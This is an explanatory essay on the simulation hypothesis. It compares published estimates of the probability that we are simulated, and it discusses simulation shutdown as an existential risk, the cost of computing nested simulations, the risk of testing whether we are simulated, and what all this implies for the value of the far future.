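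Chalmers's hypothesis covers both "pure sims", who exist only inside the simulation, and "bio-sims", who have a real body outside it. The interviewer in Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* gives Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, as an example of a bio-sim. Chalmers thinks the counting argument mainly supports the idea that we are pure sims.

This wider scope should make his number higher than an estimate for ancestor-simulations alone. But Bostrom's 20% may also have covered other kinds of simulation, since he told Tierney only that we might be in "a computer simulation". In the FAQ, he allows for simulated people who are very unlike their makers' ancestors, and says he focused on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid for them.

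Bostrom and Chalmers also treat doubts about consciousness differently. Bostrom's even split applies only if his assumptions about substrate-independence and computing power hold. Chalmers calls Bostrom's division between assumptions and conclusions "fairly arbitrary" and includes these doubts in his estimate.

Chalmers is more confident than Bostrom once both numbers include the same doubts, even though his 25% is lower than Bostrom's one-third. If simulated people are possible, Chalmers's credence that we are among them is above 50%, compared with one-third on the even split. Bostrom's one-third would fall to about 17% if his assumptions had only a 50% chance of being true. Chalmers may be more confident only because he counts more types of simulation.

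### Godfrey-Smith's objections

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, doesn't take the hypothesis seriously as a view of our actual situation. He points out that the argument is supposed to show, from mainstream science and ordinary assumptions about what intelligent agents want, that most minds like ours will be misled about where they are. So it loses much of its force whenever it relies on a step such as "who knows why they'd do it?"

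Godfrey-Smith finds no convincing motive for simulating a world like ours. He asks why a research project would simulate a whole world when it could simulate something local and brief. He thinks simulating a world with this much suffering for entertainment would be sadistic. In *The Matrix*, machines farm people for electricity, but the machines would have to feed them, and turning fuel into electricity is easier than the reverse.

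Chalmers replies that people already run simulations for science, engineering and prediction, and that scientists would have a strong motive to simulate whole universes if doing so took few resources. He adds that the argument already counts simulators' lack of interest as one of the sim blockers, and that Godfrey-Smith hasn't shown why it should get most of our credence. Chalmers is right about the form of the argument, but his 25% still depends on what would motivate simulators. Scientific curiosity is a reason to simulate universes, but less clearly a reason to fill them with billions of conscious people if unconscious stand-ins would produce the same data.

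Godfrey-Smith's longest objection is about consciousness. He draws on Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains and thinks that both the firing of individual neurons and slower electrical oscillations across large parts of the brain matter to experience. Each affects the other, and a neuron that fires at a slightly different moment can become part of a different pattern. A program could store numbers that describe these oscillations without anything in the computer oscillating in the right way. He is also unconvinced by the thought experiment in which chips replace a person's neurons one at a time and nobody notices. The chips would slightly change the timing, and then the behaviour, so we have no reason to assume experience would stay the same.

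Chalmers answers that a simulated person has to be humanlike but doesn't have to copy anyone perfectly. Brains are noisy, so they can't depend on a neuron firing at exactly the right femtosecond. He also argues that the parts of a computer really affect one another, so a simulation can reproduce the structure of the oscillations as well as describe it. He thinks neuron replacement may become possible in the coming decades and provide evidence. Godfrey-Smith responds that he never said the hypothesis needs perfect copies. He was criticizing *Reality+*, where Chalmers uses the idea of a "perfect" brain simulation to argue that computers can be conscious. The point about noise shows that exact timing isn't essential, but it doesn't settle whether the oscillations have to be physical.

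Godfrey-Smith and Chalmers also disagree about memory. According to Godfrey-Smith, anyone who suspects they are in a simulation should also suspect that their memories are fabricated, as in the film *Dark City*, where the inhabitants' memories are regularly rewritten. They would then also have to give up their assumptions about what simulators want. Chalmers holds that a simulated world is a real one made of digital objects, so most of our beliefs would still be true. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a person could think this way, but asks what reason they would have to trust memories that hidden agents control. If he is right, the objection undermines the reasoning behind any estimate, high or low, so it can't by itself justify a figure near zero.

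Chalmers then argues that even a sceptic should give each of his two conditions a probability of at least 10%. That makes at least 1% overall, which he considers enough to take the hypothesis seriously. Godfrey-Smith accepts 10% for the first condition, but calls the second, that anyone would create simulated people in huge numbers, "extremely unlikely", adding "Not 10% or 1% unlikely." His figures imply an overall probability below one in a thousand, though he doesn't multiply them himself.

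| Estimate | Simulated people like us are possible | Many are made, if possible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's own | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 25% |
| Chalmers's minimum for a sceptic | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Godfrey-Smith's answer | 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |

The two men spend most of the exchange on brains and consciousness, where they differ only by a factor of about five. They differ much more, by a factor of over 50, on whether anyone would make simulated people in large numbers.

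Godfrey-Smith's two doubts are connected. If experience requires special hardware that oscillates as a brain does, each simulated person would take more resources to run, and fewer would exist. But part of his 10% presumably covers the possibility that ordinary software is enough, in which case simulated people would take few resources. If that possibility accounts for half of the 10%, a figure below 1% overall implies a figure below 2% even when ordinary software is enough. That figure is harder to defend than his 10%, because it is a very confident prediction about every civilisation that could ever have the resources to run simulated people, and his main support for it is that he finds no good motive.

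### Higher estimates, and what a stated credence shows

Others have put the probability well above 25%. Tierney wrote that his gut feeling was "maybe better than even", because he expected civilisation to last long enough to build such computers and thought their owners would enjoy playing with history, much as people enjoy SimCity. Peter Jenkins, in a 2006 paper, called it "highly probable" that we are artificial intelligences in a historical simulation.

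Elon Musk went further at the Code Conference in 2016, where he put the chance that we are in basement reality, the level that is not itself simulated, at one in billions. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) cites the talk as "Is life a video game?" Musk's estimate requires Bostrom's first two propositions to be almost certainly false. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to nearly all civilisations dying out before they can run simulations must give about a 1% chance to being unsimulated, which is ten million times one in a billion. Bostrom writes in the FAQ that many, if not all, of the people who find it obvious which proposition is true are overconfident.

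All these numbers are judgements. A weather forecaster who says 20% can check how often it rained on days with that forecast, but nobody can check credences about simulation like this. It is also unclear how much people rely on the credences they state. Godfrey-Smith points out that 25% should be enough to affect decisions whose results we never see, such as whether to donate towards protecting places we will never visit. Chalmers told the Future of Life Institute that he mostly doesn't take the possibility into account in everyday life. This doesn't prove that he overstates his credence, since he might agree with Bostrom that being simulated would change little about how we ought to live.

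These estimates don't count as independent evidence when they agree. Bostrom and Chalmers both said 20% in 2007, but Chalmers was discussing Bostrom's argument, and nearly everyone who has given a number since has worked from the same few premises. An average of their answers would mostly reflect who was asked. Knowing which premise each person doubts is more useful. Godfrey-Smith's figure is low mainly because he thinks nobody would bother to create simulated people in such numbers, so a good reason to think someone would should raise his estimate more than any number of colleagues saying 25%.

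## Shutdown of the simulation as an existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), published before Bostrom's simulation argument appeared in a journal, ranked the shutdown of a simulation third among the possible causes of sudden human extinction. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second, while badly programmed superintelligence, engineered diseases and asteroids ranked below shutdown. Bostrom knew that some readers would find it frivolous to put such a philosophical possibility next to nuclear war. But he thought the simulation hypothesis deserved a significant probability, and that until somebody refuted the argument for it, leaving shutdown off the list would be "intellectually dishonest".

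Bostrom ordered the list only "roughly" by probability and meant it more as a starting point for discussion than as a firm claim. He gave no probability for shutdown. The list doesn't show that he thought shutdown a greater danger overall than superintelligence, because superintelligence appears again in the paper among futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but wastes most of its potential. His only overall figure is that setting the probability of existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided". This figure covers all types of disaster together and is unrelated to Chalmers's 25% for being in a simulation.

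Shutdown may not fit Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk, which concerns the fate of Earth-originating intelligent life. If our simulators are descended from the original humans, that life would continue outside the simulation. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, answers a similar point by noting that many cosmologists expect life elsewhere in the universe, but few people would take much comfort in that if the Earth were about to be destroyed. For the people inside the simulation, shutdown would be as bad as any other extinction, unless the simulators moved them elsewhere first.

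### The direct risk and the indirect one

The direct risk is the chance that we are in a simulation and that the simulators stop it:

P(shutdown) = P(simulated) × P(shutdown, if simulated)

This estimate uses 20% for the first factor, which was Bostrom's gut feeling in 2007. Nobody has data on the second factor, so its values here are invented. If simulators stop one simulation like ours in a thousand each century, the risk is 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.02% a century. If they stop one in ten, it is 2%. Replacing Bostrom's 20% with Chalmers's 25% would only raise that 2% to 2.5%, while the choice between the two hazards changes the answer a hundredfold. For people whose credence in the hypothesis is about this size, the unknown hazard therefore matters much more than the exact credence. The credence matters more for a sceptic such as Godfrey-Smith, whose figures imply less than 0.1%, because it keeps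 the risk below 0.01% a century even with the higher hazard.

Our survival so far seems to be evidence against a high risk of shutdown. If the risk were a constant 10% each century, a simulation would have only about a 0.5% chance of lasting through the fifty centuries of recorded history. But the simulators could have started the program recently and given us a made-up past, and only people whose simulations are still running can make this calculation. The risk might also be mostly in the future.

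The simulation argument affects estimates of extinction risk even for someone who is sure she is not simulated. Suppose she assigns a probability of one third to each of Bostrom's three propositions and treats them as exclusive. If she then rules out the simulation hypothesis and splits its third equally between the other two, her credence that almost all civilisations fail to reach the posthuman stage rises from 33% to 50%. A species could fail to reach that stage without going extinct soon, by staying near our level of technology for a very long time.

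For this reason, Bostrom wrote in 2003 that we may hope to be in a simulation, unless simulators usually stop a simulation before it reaches the posthuman stage. Suppose that unsimulated civilisations survive if the first proposition is false, and that only shutdown can stop a simulated one. Then an unsimulated civilisation has a 50% chance of failing on these credences, so being simulated is better news only if the chance of shutdown before the posthuman stage is below 50%.

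### Computing cost

Simulating people like us takes little computing power by posthuman standards. It would take much more if those people built planet-sized computers, since the computer running the simulation would have to do all the calculations that the simulated machines appear to do. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power, in which case we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman.

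Simulations inside simulations make the problem worse. If every simulated civilisation ran a million simulations of its own, there would be 10^84 simulations fourteen levels down, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer with finite resources could support that many for long.

But the simulators could intervene before the simulation needed too much computing power, and Bostrom notes in his FAQ that even ending a civilisation need not mean ending the individuals in it. They could also run the program more slowly, which nobody inside would notice. The growing demand for computing power is therefore a good reason to expect the simulators to do something as we approach the posthuman stage, but a weaker reason to expect them to kill everyone.

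### Running our own simulations

Greene, a philosopher, thinks that starting our own ancestor-simulations would be especially dangerous, because it could set off runaway demand for computing power just when we had the strongest evidence that we were simulated ourselves. Programmers today usually stop and restart a runaway program, and our simulators might do the same. They could instead alter our simulation so that our computers failed or we lost interest in building them, but changes that large would make the simulation useless for studying history.

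His example is Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that can run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, because it would then kill her. Not running it is worth 0.

Margaret can't tell whether she is the original or a simulation, but all the Margarets have the same reasons and will probably make the same choice. If she decides to run the program, the original probably did too, so nearly all Margarets are simulated and she should expect a result close to −1. If she decides against it, the original probably did too, and she is probably the original.

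Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what you should expect once you learn that you have chosen it, Margaret should therefore not run the program. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, and some of its defenders think it gives no stable answer here. As Margaret becomes surer that she will run the program, she should also become surer that it would kill her, but running it looks safer as she becomes surer that she won't.

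We are less certain than Margaret that running simulations would get us shut down, but we have more to lose. If a shutdown would be 1,000 times as bad as the results would be good, and p is the chance of shutdown, the expected value of running the simulations is (1 − p) − 1,000p, which is negative once p is above about 0.1%. Greene compares the decision to the safety review of the Large Hadron Collider. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that its experiments would cause a giant implosion, only extreme rewards could have justified continuing.

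Greene also sees this as a reason to believe we are not simulated, since other civilisations would have the same motive to abstain. Like Harris's similar argument, this one is weak because it requires nearly all of them to abstain. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, and add that alien simulators might not reason as we do. Greene's practical advice doesn't depend on what other civilisations do. Following it also requires no sacrifice at present, because we can't yet build ancestor-simulations.

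### Testing whether we are in a simulation

Greene also worries that physical tests of the simulation hypothesis, such as looking for traces of a grid in cosmic rays, could lead the simulators to shut us down. He compares them to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A test that finds nothing would teach us very little, while a successful one would be something no unsimulated civilisation could achieve, and may change the course of our history. A researcher studying the causes of the First World War would need many simulations that stay faithful to how real societies behave, and might then discard ours.

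Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Greene's *New York Times* article in *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019). He argued that anyone able to simulate billions of people could easily monitor them, and would learn of the experiment years in advance from the newspaper. He added that simulators who cared about the result could fake it, and that they would also have seen many earlier simulated civilisations think of the same test.

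Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, question whether the simulators would mind if we discovered that we are simulated. The simulators may suspect that they are simulated themselves, and would then want to know how a society reacts to finding out. Even if they care only about ordinary history, the discovery might hardly change it. People would still have wars and a changing climate to deal with, and many already believe that someone created the world. A faulty experiment could also convince an unsimulated society that it was simulated, so simulators could learn about such societies by watching how we responded.

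Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also reject the appeal to caution. Simulators might end our world if we found out we were in a simulation, but they might also end it if we never found out, so a rule against taking any such risk would forbid both testing and not testing.

In the FAQ, Bostrom partly agrees with Greene. He doubts that anyone can design a decisive test, but thinks it would probably be wiser not to run one. He exempts philosophical arguments, since simulated and unsimulated civilisations would both come up with them and draw the same conclusions.

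The danger Greene describes requires simulators who care whether we find out but still let the experiment succeed, which seems unlikely. They could keep the simulation useful for research by faking the reading to show what physicists in an unsimulated world would have seen. Careless simulators might not bother, but they might not notice our discovery either. The risk from testing therefore looks much smaller than the risk from using too much computing power, which Alexander also considers more serious. He expects that we will have superintelligent machines to advise us by the time it matters, but if building them uses up the computing power, the advice may come too late.

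### How long simulations last

Turchin and colleagues try to estimate the hazard by asking what simulations are for. Simulators might run some to learn how a civilisation first builds AI more capable than itself. They might run others to measure how often civilisations destroy themselves, which would help explain why the simulators see no aliens. They might also want entertainment, or to bring back the dead by recreating their lives.

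Turchin and colleagues list ten causes of shutdown in order of likelihood. The most likely is an overloaded computer. The second is that the simulation has served its purpose once advanced AI appears, and the third is a catastrophe that the simulators set out to study. The inhabitants' discovery that they are simulated ranks fifth. They conclude that most of the likely types of simulation will end within hundreds of years. The exception is the type that resurrects the dead, whose inhabitants would move on to an afterlife.

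The order of the list reflects their own judgement, and the conclusion relies heavily on the idea that short simulations need less computing power and so are more numerous. Greater numbers alone don't make short simulations a special concern for us, because with a constant population, fifty simulations of a century each contain no more life than one simulation of 5,000 years. Simulators would also have to aim the short ones at our period. If they spend equal computing power on both lengths and set all the short simulations in the twenty-first century, there are fifty short versions of our century for every long one, and a simulated person living now has a 98% chance of being in a short one. If they spread the short simulations evenly over the 5,000 years, the chance is 50%. Our century might well interest them, especially if it is when civilisations first build advanced AI, but this is a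 guess.

Turchin and colleagues also apply a version of the Doomsday argument. If now is a random moment in our simulation, we should expect about as much time ahead of us as behind us. They suggest that simulations of civilisations in danger would start at the beginning of the twentieth century and run for about 150 years, which would put the end around 2050. That date follows from the length they chose. The Doomsday argument also needs a more controversial premise than the bland indifference principle.

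In a 2024 reply to Chalmers, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that we can't be confident that a simulation containing us would be larger than a city or have a long past. Chalmers had answered that a large world with a long history is the simpler hypothesis, but Schwitzgebel thinks savings in computing power could easily outweigh simplicity. If he is right, the average hazard of shutdown could be very high. This would have less effect on planning, though, because nobody inside a simulation that lasts one afternoon could do much about the shutdown before it happened.

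The risk of shutdown accumulates when simulations run inside other simulations, because a shutdown at any level ends everything below it. The philosopher Émile Torres pointed this out in 2014, as Turchin and colleagues report. If ten simulations are nested and each has an independent 0.1% chance of shutdown per century, the total risk is about 1%. If each has a 10% chance, the total is about 65%. Turchin and colleagues note that simulated time may run faster than time outside. If it ran a thousand times faster, a century for us would last about five weeks for the simulators one level up, leaving far less time for them to lose interest or have a power cut.

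### Whether anyone can lower the risk

A shutdown is harder to guard against than an asteroid impact, because nobody can observe the simulators and advice about pleasing them conflicts. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How to Live in a Simulation* (2001), recommended among other things that people "be more entertaining and praiseworthy". That might help if the simulators want to be amused, but if they are studying ordinary history, they could find people who perform for an audience useless. Bostrom thinks that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that others partly outweigh them. He advises doing roughly what we should do if we are not simulated.

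Saad (2023) makes a stranger proposal in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*. He distinguishes "doom simulations", whose inhabitants will succumb to a catastrophe whatever they do, from "salvation simulations", whose inhabitants are safe but have misleading evidence that they are in danger. If we learned that our civilisation would one day run huge numbers of salvation simulations, we should become more confident that we live in one. Saad suggests that people could bring about this good news by setting up a fund to pay for salvation simulations.

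The fund would not change which type of simulation we are in. Evidential decision theory can still recommend it because choosing it is evidence of a good outcome, but causal decision theory doesn't count that evidence in its favor. It also matters whether anyone will be able to build such simulations. If technological progress continues for the next century, Saad estimates a 60% chance, roughly, that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he estimates about a 75% chance that people or their successors will run them on a large scale, which makes the combined chance about 45%. Saad offers this as a forecast about our future, not as the probability that we are simulated now.

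Bostrom thinks simulation is more relevant to how we create superintelligence, a decision people are already making. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he suggests that powerful beings elsewhere, possibly including our simulators, may share certain norms. We would then have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms rather than one that serves only human interests. He writes in the FAQ that such considerations may also affect what a superintelligence chooses to do. The subject is therefore worth studying before anyone builds one, but it gives little practical guidance so far because nobody knows what the norms are.

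### What it does to the value of the far future

Many people who work on existential risk do so because the future could contain vastly more people than the present. In a simple model, a high chance of shutdown weakens that reason only a little. Suppose that protecting the far future does a million times as much good as spending the same effort on people alive today. A 20% chance that we are in a simulation that will end soon would reduce the expected multiple to 800,000, which would change very few decisions.

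In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Brian Tomasik argues for a much larger cut to the value of actions aimed at the far future. He thinks you should treat your choice as the choice of all your copies, because they reason as you do and will decide the same way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that you have no simulated copies, and a 20% chance that you have a million of them in short simulations. If helping people now does 1 unit of good in each world, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1,000,001, or about 200,000. An action aimed at the far future does good only in the original's world, because the simulations end too soon. If it does 1,000,000 units of good there, it is worth about five times as much as helping people now, rather than a million times as much.

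Tomasik gives a more general formula for the value of aiming at the far future (L) compared with the near term (S):

L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

- T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience than the same amount today. He guesses 10,000.
- D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future. He guesses 1/1,000.
- E/N is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, divided by the amount an average civilisation will create later. It may be less than 10^-30.
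- F is the share of that later experience that belongs to simulations of planets at about our stage. He guesses one in a million.

If there are no simulations, F is zero and the far future is at least 10^31 times as important. With his guess for F, the ratio drops to 10^7. Even a 1% chance that simulations are as common as he guesses lowers the ratio to about 10^9.

The far future matters more than the near term in all these cases. With Tomasik's values for T and D, it would matter ten times as much even if F were 1. The near term matters more only if T × D is smaller than F, for instance if the far future is much harder to influence than he assumes. Tomasik admits that F could be anywhere from nearly 1 to less than 10^-15, and at 10^-15 the far future would matter 10^16 times as much. Someone who counts only the effects of her own single choice can reject the calculation and keep the 0.8V.
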